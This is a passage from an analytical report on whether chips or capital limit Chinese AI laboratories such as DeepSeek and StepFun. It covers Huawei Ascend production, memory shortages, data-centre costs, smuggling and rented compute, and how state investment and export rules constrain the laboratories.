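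StepFun is the intermediate case. It has well-known private shareholders but a smaller international reputation than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and most of the new investors in its January round were state bodies. State money can evidently keep a less famous laboratory going, but the whole round, including private money, was about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek raised in the same year.

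## The view that chips, not money, limit the laboratories

DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan in two rounds in 2026, far more than its founder, Liang Wenfeng, expected it to be able to spend on chips that year. In May, before the first round closed, he reportedly told investors that the purchasing department would have done superbly if DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. At that pace, the money would last almost eight years.

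On this view, more money cannot buy a laboratory chips that export controls withhold and Chinese factories cannot yet make. The state's small stakes in the laboratories would therefore hardly matter, but its spending on chip factories would matter a great deal once they were producing those chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that China's leading model builders have repeatedly named access to compute as a core constraint on competing with American developers.

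### Liang Wenfeng on chips and money

Liang took this position in a 2024 interview, long before DeepSeek had outside investors. His hedge fund was still paying for everything, but he said that money had never been the problem and that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips.

Liang's 2026 remarks come from a leaked PDF, presented as a transcript of DeepSeek's four-hour investor meeting, that began to circulate in July. According to the business news site Huxiu, the file dates the meeting to 20 May, software produced the transcript from audio, and names and numbers may be wrong. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. But DeepSeek paused its second funding round partly because Liang was annoyed that his remarks had got out, which suggests that at least some of them are genuine.

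ifeng Tech's version, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), gives DeepSeek's computing power as equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang put the largest foreign models at about 800 billion active parameters and Chinese ones at tens of billions. He thought that training a model as large as the foreign ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. He would have liked to spend all the new money within six months, because an Nvidia chip was worth more to him than cash in the bank.

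Liang was hopeful about Huawei. He expected the industry to accept within a year that software for Chinese chips was good enough, which would leave production capacity as the bottleneck. He thought four Ascend 950s could do the work of one Nvidia chip, though two years later and at a somewhat higher price. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* separately supports his interest in these chips. It cites two people with knowledge of his comments to investors, who said he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

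A founder who is raising money has little reason to tell investors that he will struggle to spend it, so that remark is fairly credible. But the chip shortage is also a convenient explanation for being behind, and in Tencent Tech's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, Liang gives two reasons why DeepSeek has less compute than its American rivals. Chips are hard to buy in China, and Chinese companies invest much less capital. DeepSeek also had a use for investors' money that did not depend on chips. Liang describes keeping his staff as the company's one essential interest, and says the funding round greatly reduced the risk of losing them because their share options were now worth a lot.

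Liang was inconsistent about data annotation, the work of preparing examples for a model to learn from. In the English translation by Momentum Works, a consultancy, he first says DeepSeek's level of investment can't support as much high-quality annotation as American companies pay for. Later he says the limit is time, and that more money would not speed up annotation.

### How a factory turns a wafer into an AI processor

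A foundry uses light to print billions of transistors onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to use older machines, which must expose the same layer several times to print fine enough patterns. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the process that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Chinese-made machines that could close this gap will probably not arrive until after 2030.

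The foundry then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies and discards those with defects. The share that works is the yield. If defects fall evenly over the wafer, a standard approximation is:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the die)

Large dies fail most often, because each has more room for a defect. Huawei's 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. If half of the larger dies failed, only about a third of the smaller ones would fail at the same defect rate, so each wafer would give almost a third more usable silicon. However, the smaller processor can do less. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that SMIC's yields were below 50% while TSMC's were about 90%. With those yields, SMIC would need 1.8 times as many wafers as TSMC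 for the same number of working dies, and state support helped to cover the extra cost.

In packaging, a factory mounts the working dies next to high-bandwidth memory on a base layer with thousands of tiny wires. A mistake at this stage can ruin both the dies and the memory. Packaging is becoming more important to Huawei, which plans for its Ascend 970 in 2028 to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package.

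The memory is difficult to make because a manufacturer has to produce ordinary memory dies, thin them, stack them and connect them vertically. CXMT and the smaller Chinese manufacturer XMC are only beginning to do this in volume.

### Why memory runs short first

Huawei's product range is good evidence that memory is scarcer than processing dies. Half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 use a slower kind of memory common in phones and laptops. Huawei would have little reason to use this memory if it had plenty of high-bandwidth memory.

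| Huawei processor | Estimated units, 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled by the end of 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | |

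The slower memory suits the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. It is much less suited to the next stage, because the model has to fetch its parameters again for every token it generates.

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million processors, or 16%, have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese companies collected more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted their export in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Huawei also got processing dies from abroad. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for about 1.5 million 910C processors at two dies each.

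State funds have invested at every step of chip production, including in SMIC, CXMT and a maker of chip-stacking machines. The money can cover the cost of poor yields and pay for new production lines, but the laboratories have to wait for the extra output. Epoch AI's forecast uses estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts each month for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

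CXMT can now also raise private money. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the company was worth about 500 billion yuan after its first day of trading this summer, and that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. A shortage of capital is therefore unlikely to hold back Chinese memory production over the next two years. The agreement also shows how a rich customer can reserve supply.

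### Two forecasts of Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million processors in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the performance, so it produces less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei, the figure would be only 6%.

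For later years, Epoch AI estimates how many processors Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. It starts with CXMT's wafers, allows for yields and assumes a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. It also assumes that Huawei gets everything XMC makes and a share of CXMT's output that falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. The estimate for 2028 is about 1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

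The 4% and 1% figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes foreign and slower memory and the second does not. Chinese high-bandwidth memory supports only about 120,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's output in 2026, so the forecast implies that this part of production will grow more than eightfold by 2028. Huawei could also still use slower memory or smuggled stacks in 2028. But even if smuggled memory were ten times China's own supply to Huawei, the company would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

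The model also separates the shortage of memory from the weakness of the chips:

2026: 73 times as much usable memory × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte = a gap of about 200 times

2028: 11 times as much usable memory × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte = a gap of about 100 times

Memory accounts for most of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output today. By 2028, memory and SMIC's transistors are about equally important, because CXMT will have expanded while Nvidia will have moved to much faster designs. SMIC's transistors would by then limit what investment in memory factories could achieve, and money can't overcome that limit without better machines. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory speed, where Huawei's output using Chinese memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

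McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025 by comparing Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. The analysis included a generous scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's still fell from 5% to 2%. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000 chips in 2025, but the conclusion holds because Nvidia's chips perform so much better.

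McGuire wants the United States to keep its controls, and also argues that Chinese cloud companies spent little because they could not get chips. Goldman Sachs expected their capital expenditure to stay roughly flat. Rhodium Group has since forecast that Chinese AI capital expenditure will double in 2026, which suggests that a shortage of chips doesn't stop companies from spending, though part of the increase may reflect higher prices.

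Both forecasts also cover only Huawei. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 processors in 2025, and Cunningham lists several smaller suppliers. Laboratories can use these chips for experiments and serving users, but there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model on chips from several makers.

### The argument for judging whole systems

Comparisons of single chips may be unfair to Huawei, because laboratories train large models on many chips at once. Liao argues in *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet* that Huawei makes up for weak processors by joining many more of them with fast optical links, so that they behave like one machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 beats Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system on every measure below except power consumption.

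| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | About 300 × 10¹⁵ | About 180 × 10¹⁵ |
| High-bandwidth memory, terabytes | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computation, which is tolerable in a country with cheap power. Liao presents the system as the best that China can obtain and improve.

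Epoch AI is more sceptical about the next version, the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips, so data between distant chips must pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this matters. It should matter least for the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese laboratories favour, because most messages between the chips that hold different experts are tiny.

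Cunningham tested Liang's four-to-one ratio by comparing the GB300 with the Ascend 950DT. One GB300 has about twice the memory and memory bandwidth of a 950DT, and does three to five times as much work when serving users. In frontier training, which depends more on raw arithmetic and constant communication between chips, it does eight to ten times as much. Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for serving a model but far too favourable to Huawei for training one. These are engineering estimates, since few measurements from real training runs on Huawei's newer chips are public.

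By Cunningham's ratio, replacing the 50,000 GB300s in Liang's example in training would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, not 200,000. Huawei will make only about 320,000 of the 950DT, the version with high-bandwidth memory, in 2026.

Training a less ambitious model is feasible. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the main training run for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about seven weeks, with a range of five weeks to almost five months depending on failures and efficiency. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five days. With experiments included, a laboratory would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year.

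Better systems let a laboratory do more with the chips it gets, but they also use up chips faster. Huawei's entire 2026 output of the 950DT would fill only 39 of its largest SuperPoDs.

### What DeepSeek's money would buy

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives a rough price for Chinese computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. DeepSeek's second funding round raised $15.8 billion:

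$6.4 billion ÷ 81,000 = about $79,000 per H100-equivalent

$15.8 billion ÷ $79,000 = about 200,000 H100-equivalents

The round would therefore pay for a site two and a half times the size of Horinger. Epoch AI puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. DeepSeek's 200,000 would be a sixth of that. It would be ten times what Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had in May, but about an eighth of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI.

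This calculation assumes that DeepSeek spends the whole round on one site, pays nothing for staff or electricity, and gets the same price as Huawei, which makes its own chips. It also depends on Epoch AI's cost estimate, which works out at about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of Horinger's construction, so it seems to be based on the site's power use rather than on invoices. The chips at Horinger are mostly older and use a lot of power, so an estimate based on power would make them look expensive.

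Chip prices suggest that $79,000 per H100-equivalent is at least plausible. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT, which has half the processing power of an H100, costs about $20,000, or $40,000 per H100-equivalent. If servers add 38%, as they do for Nvidia's chips, the price rises to about $55,000. That leaves about $24,000 for networks, power equipment and the building.

Supply is a bigger problem than price. To get 200,000 H100-equivalents, DeepSeek would need about 400,000 950DT chips, more than Huawei will make for all its customers this year. Huawei has reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascends. At $20,000 each, these would cost about 2.2 billion yuan, or 1.4% of what DeepSeek has raised.

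Construction also takes time. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, the first building opened in June 2025, and the site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents only in August 2026. The world's largest AI data centre had been that size two years earlier. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then, and it passed 200,000 in February 2025. If DeepSeek took two years to build its site and the record kept doubling at that rate, the world's largest site would be about ten times bigger by the time DeepSeek finished.

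State money spent on power would buy less compute in China than in America. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Horinger uses 18% as much power but has 7% as much compute.

### Imports, rented chips and smuggling

Foreign chips are the quickest way around the limits of Chinese factories. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. McGuire notes that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell there before. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, which together would have over twice the processing power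 of Huawei's output for 2026.

Beijing can block a sale that the United States has approved. McGuire regards its earlier refusal to let companies import the H20 as a bargaining tactic. The December decision had not ended the shortage by May, when Liang was reportedly still complaining that chips were expensive and hard to buy.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and in July 2026 they reportedly still did so for most frontier training. At the time of McGuire's analysis, American rules let them use advanced Nvidia chips through a foreign cloud but not own them. At $2 per chip-hour, 20 billion yuan would rent about 170,000 H800s for a year, if a cloud company had that many available. Renting is therefore the clearest case of a laboratory turning money into compute quickly. But Rhodium Group warns that new American restrictions could end these rentals, and some people in Washington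 are already calling for limits on remote access.

Customs records provide some support for Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI compute through 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI regards the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The records do not list what was in each server, so the evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that buyers willing to pay and take legal risks could obtain large numbers of chips.

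### How money turns into chips

If the supply of chips were completely fixed, extra money would only change who gets them, but that still matters a great deal to an individual laboratory. Z.ai eased its compute shortage after raising money, and some of the capacity it bought may otherwise have gone to a poorer company. A state fund that invests in one laboratory can help it in this way without increasing the country's total supply of chips.

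Bidding can also raise prices for everyone. Higher prices do add some supply, because they make it worthwhile for foreign clouds to rent to Chinese customers, for smugglers to take more risks and for owners of idle clusters to repair and connect them.

Liang thinks the available chips would be more useful if fewer companies competed for them. In the Momentum Works translation, he says perhaps three American companies build foundation models while China has far too many, and he expects three or four to remain in serious competition. Mergers or closures could give each remaining company a larger cluster without any increase in chip production. State investors have done little to speed up this consolidation, since they own shares in at least four rival laboratories.

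Laboratories can also keep old chips longer. Liang reportedly expects Nvidia's chips to last five years and Huawei's no more than three, after which they use too much electricity for the work they do. At Horinger, an H100-equivalent draws about 2.1 kilowatts, which costs around $950 a year at Inner Mongolia's electricity price, excluding cooling. Its $79,000 purchase price, spread over three years, is more than $26,000 a year. An old Ascend is therefore well worth running while new ones are scarce, unless the building has no spare power or space. Cunningham infers from the memory limits Meituan described that the company trained LongCat-2.0 on processors like the 2022 Ascend 910B.

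The faster a laboratory's chip purchases grow, the less it gains from keeping chips longer. If it buys the same number every year, keeping each chip for four years instead of three gives it a third more chips. If its purchases double every year, the extra year adds only 7%, because most of its chips are new.

Factory investment can raise the total by much more, but too slowly to help much if a laboratory needs a cluster in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under a very optimistic assumption about China's memory capacity that year. That is 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026, but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

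Having chips also isn't enough if engineers can't use them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. More use should improve Huawei's software, because laboratories find faults that Huawei can then fix. Money speeds this up only if it pays for the few engineers who know these chips.

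### When money would become the limit

Capital becomes the limit when sellers offer a laboratory more chips than it can afford. The threshold is:

chips a laboratory can afford each year = money available for compute each year ÷ cost per H100-equivalent

If DeepSeek spent everything from its two funding rounds on compute over three years, it would have about 52 billion yuan a year. Three years is the useful life Liang gives Huawei's chips. At Horinger's price, 52 billion yuan would buy about 97,000 H100-equivalents. The 20 billion yuan that Liang would have been delighted to spend in 2026 would buy about 37,000. At the same price, supply to DeepSeek would have to rise to about 2.6 times that number before its money ran short. In practice the threshold is lower, because DeepSeek also has to pay for staff, data and electricity.

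Across the whole country, the $139 billion that Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend on AI in 2026 would buy about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's price. Huawei will make half that number. The comparison is loose because some of the $139 billion pays for foreign chips and equipment abroad, but Chinese companies together could probably pay for much more than Huawei can deliver. If 2 million H200s did arrive in one year on top of Huawei's output, buyers might not have enough money for all the chips, unless the H200s cost much less per unit of compute than Horinger did.

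Cheaper chips would raise the threshold. At half of Horinger's price, DeepSeek could afford 194,000 H100-equivalents a year and the larger companies about 3.5 million.

Money is already the limit for some laboratories. At Horinger's price, the 5 billion yuan that StepFun raised in January would buy about 9,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what DeepSeek reportedly already had in May. StepFun could spend several times as much before it reached the supply limit that Liang described. State money can therefore still add to its compute, even if that leaves fewer chips for another laboratory.

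## The view that state money costs the laboratories freedom of action

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, which delayed R2. This account comes from a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

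A laboratory as short of cash as StepFun has good reason to take public money, but sceptics point to cases like DeepSeek's R2. A government that pays for data centres wants Chinese chips in them, and it may want a say in who else can invest. Foreign governments may also treat a company with state shareholders as part of the state. Any of this could slow a laboratory down or limit what it can do.

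R2 also shows the argument's weakest point. In 2025 the Chinese state owned no part of DeepSeek, yet regulators could press it to change chips. The argument therefore depends on whether a laboratory could have avoided each restriction by turning down state money.

### Chinese chips in state-funded data centres

The clearest condition attached to public money concerns hardware. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two sources, that new data-centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to the version of the report published by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force, but the entry dates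 from the day of the Reuters report, so it doesn't show what happened afterwards.

The draft national computing plan, which was still at an early stage in June, has a looser target. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the network's core technology, including AI chips, and government bonds would pay for much of it, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). The plan would relax the 2025 guidance if the other 20% could include foreign AI chips.

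Neither rule affects a laboratory that rents from a foreign cloud or from a Chinese one built without state funds. The laboratories reportedly did most of their frontier training on Nvidia chips abroad, so the guidance has probably changed their habits less than it has changed what the state can offer them. A new state-funded data centre can't give them the Nvidia cluster that many would prefer. This matters little while those chips are unavailable anyway, but it would matter more once deliveries started. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to Chinese buyers, but no shipments had begun by June.

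The rule's reach depends on what counts as "any state funds". A city grant to a private data centre might qualify, and so might state equity in a laboratory that builds its own data centre. On the narrow count, state-linked investors supplied about 8% of what DeepSeek raised in 2026. If regulators treated that as state funding for a DeepSeek data centre, an investment with almost no votes attached would determine which chips the company could install. This would be the most serious of the hardware conditions, but there are no reports of regulators reading the rule this way.

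Laboratories also have a commercial reason to support Chinese chips. In May, nine Chinese chips from suppliers including Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads passed a security review that allows their use in sensitive sectors. A laboratory that wants customers in those sectors needs models that run well on the approved chips, regardless of who owns the laboratory. Each additional make of chip it supports adds to the work.

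### What it takes to move a model to Huawei's chips

Training software relies on kernels, which are short programs that tell a processor how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers tune each kernel to the way a particular chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units. To move from Nvidia to Ascend, they have to:

1. rewrite the kernels for the new chip;
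2. check that the results match the old ones closely enough;
3. make the new kernels fast;
4. repeat the process for the software that passes data between chips.

The checking matters more for training than for serving users. A small numerical error may hardly change one answer, but in training each step starts from the results of the last, so errors can build up until the run fails.

According to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025), DeepSeek used Ascend chips only to run R2, not to train it, even with Huawei's engineers in its office. TrendForce and The Decoder both rely on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, so their reports count as one piece of evidence. That evidence supports the claims that R2 was delayed and that engineers lost time. DeepSeek has not published what the attempt cost.

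Some of that effort has since produced results. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, described progress in June on refining an already trained model, though training, a much more complex process, was still difficult on Chinese chips. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six software tools, including kernels and a language for writing them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade, because Huawei has no frontier laboratory of its own to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

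DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper report relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If that works, the R2 failure will look more like an early setback in a worthwhile long-term effort. Other laboratories would benefit too, because they can use the code DeepSeek has released. If V5 is also late, the case that Chinese chips hold DeepSeek back will be much stronger.

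It would still be hard to say how much of the delay the government caused. Regulators encouraged the first attempt, but American export controls made Nvidia's chips scarce, and The Information reported that Liang Wenfeng told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. Even a laboratory with no state shareholders or official encouragement would have reason to learn to use the only advanced chips it could count on buying.

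### Whose money a laboratory may take

In April 2026 China's planning agency and other regulators restricted the laboratories' choice of investors. They told several private technology companies to reject American capital in funding rounds unless the government had explicitly approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Moonshot and StepFun received this guidance. Quartz (2026) reported that regulators had separately told ByteDance it needed approval for sales of existing shares to American investors. Reuters corrected its summary of the same Bloomberg story to say that regulators had "decided on" restrictions for ByteDance, not "told" the company about them.

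The guidance was part of Beijing's response to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. The planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the deal that month, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Beijing was worried about Chinese technology leaving the country, and it made no exception for companies without state shareholders.

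Washington had already closed off much of this money. The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, uses the amount of computation behind a model as one of its tests:

| Operations used to train the model | What the US rule requires of an American investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ | Report the investment to the Treasury |
| More than 10²⁵ | Do not invest |

Stricter limits apply to military uses and to models trained mainly on biological data. The run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations that would cost about $6.7 million on rented H800s falls in the reporting band. A run the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, at about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, is right at the limit for a ban, and more laboratories cross that limit as they train larger models.

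Most American venture firms could not invest in a laboratory above that limit even with Beijing's approval. The Chinese guidance has more effect on money that the US rule exempts or doesn't reach. One exemption covers publicly traded shares, so American investors can still buy into Z.ai and MiniMax in Hong Kong. They can't use it to invest in Moonshot or StepFun, which have no listed shares.

The guidance does not appear to have left Moonshot short of money. Its valuation rose about twelvefold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, four months after the regulators' instruction. American bidders might have offered better terms, but nobody has reported a deal that fell through because approval was refused. The guidance may affect StepFun more, since it already depended heavily on city and district funds. With fewer foreign investors to turn to, StepFun would find it harder to refuse state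 money or negotiate the terms.

Officials may also restrict who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. One of The Straits Times' sources said they raised the idea at meetings in the early summer.

### Shares a company may have to buy back

Redemption clauses, which most Chinese venture deals contain, are a more direct threat to a founder, who is often personally liable. Suppose a fund invests 1 billion yuan on condition that the laboratory lists within five years or returns the money with simple interest of 8% a year. If the laboratory misses the deadline, it owes:

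1 billion yuan × (1 + 5 × 8%) = 1.4 billion yuan

By then the laboratory may have spent the original billion on rented computing, which leaves it with no assets to sell. If the founder is liable, the fund can pursue the founder's personal assets. The laboratory therefore has reason, long before the deadline, to drop slow research, chase revenue, or go public at a low price. StepFun's terms are not public, but on the same terms its 5 billion yuan January round would become a debt of 7 billion yuan.

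The state can also make the listing deadline harder to meet. Graylin and colleagues found that Beijing was reluctant to see leading companies list abroad. China's STAR Market accepts unprofitable companies, but at lower valuations than foreign exchanges, so Hong Kong remains the main route to foreign capital. Whether a founder can keep a promise to list therefore depends partly on officials.

Private funds use redemption clauses too, so a laboratory cannot avoid them just by rejecting state investors. State investors may enforce them more strictly, since they seem more afraid of losses, but there is no known case of a state fund demanding its money back from a frontier laboratory. StepFun and Moonshot are the laboratories most likely to be exposed. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where the exchange requires redemption rights to end when a company lists. Most of DeepSeek's outside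 investors accepted a five-year lock-up, which is nearly the opposite of a redemption clause.

### Z.ai on the US Entity List

The Entity List is a US Commerce Department register of foreign organisations. American suppliers need a licence to sell to them, as do foreign suppliers of many products containing American technology. The department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, and several subsidiaries in January 2025, saying that they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis.

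The department gave Z.ai's work as its reason for the designation, which came six months before the two Shanghai state investors bought in. The case is therefore poor evidence that having state shareholders gets a company blacklisted. Z.ai's many public-sector customers could have added to American suspicion, but the department did not give them as a reason.

The listing severely restricted Z.ai's access to chips. Z.ai had to move to Chinese processors earlier and more completely than its rivals. Other Chinese companies may be able to buy H200s if shipments begin, but Z.ai would still need its own licence. The effect on its customers is much less visible. The list restricts what companies can sell to Z.ai but doesn't stop foreigners from buying its models, and its sales to developers abroad have grown quickly since the listing.

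Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, reports that central and local governments were both seeking equity in start-ups. He says companies that planned to expand internationally often resisted because state ownership can become a liability abroad. This is the best evidence that companies see a drawback in taking state money. However, it is one observer's account of start-ups in general, and he does not name a laboratory that refused state investment for this reason.

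The concern makes sense because the laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue outside China. The size of the stake may matter little. Graylin calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned", although state-linked investors hold less than 5% of it even on the broad count. A foreign ministry or bank deciding whether to use DeepSeek's models could easily react to the label without checking the percentage.

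### Limits on exporting models

Beijing has also considered restricting what laboratories release. The Straits Times reported that the Ministry of Commerce led meetings in June and early July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. Officials also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. Later that month, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that industry participants had warned regulators against tighter controls.

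In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for AI that was secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. Laboratories were still releasing open models.

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The commerce ministry gave the risk of AI-generated malicious code as one reason and denied that the changes targeted any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

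*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) takes its details of the draft export controls from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what the government classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten.

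LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters and about 10²⁵ operations, is below the first two. A model on the scale Liang wants to match would not be. With 800 billion active parameters and as many training tokens as LongCat-2.0, it would need:

6 × 800 billion × 35 trillion = about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The rule would thus affect the laboratories' next generation of models more than most of their current ones. The ranking test could apply to a smaller model much sooner, and a laboratory can't control its model's rank, which depends on what competitors release.

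Even so, the draft does not restrict the laboratories' main foreign business. It excludes access through websites, apps and online interfaces, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A delay to an open release could raise a laboratory's income by preventing other companies from immediately selling access to the same model, as they did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. It would also slow adoption abroad, which matters more to a company like DeepSeek that has built its reputation on open models.

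The draft rules could also affect training abroad, because a laboratory that rents chips in Southeast Asia has to send its training software there, and perhaps an unfinished model. The draft offers simplified licensing to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas, but it is unclear whether that would cover rented ones. If not, the rules could slow laboratories' training on Nvidia's best chips. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules may differ.

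Registration was already compulsory for certain technology transfers from 16 October. According to the CCTV-affiliated account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it within six days and could release open models and license them overseas. DeepSeek has state shareholders, while MiniMax has no known state investor of any size. The two cases give no sign that state ownership affects registration, but they are too few to rule it out.

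### Reports of interference

No laboratory appears to have said publicly that a state shareholder interfered in its research or blocked a model. Laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing open models. They regarded Alibaba's decision to keep some of its models closed as a business choice. Graylin notes that this is hard to reconcile with the reports of export limits. The leaders may not have known about the discussions, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the limits may have been narrower than reported.

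A company's silence is weak evidence, because a company that needs regulators' approval to raise money or export a model has good reason not to complain about them in public.

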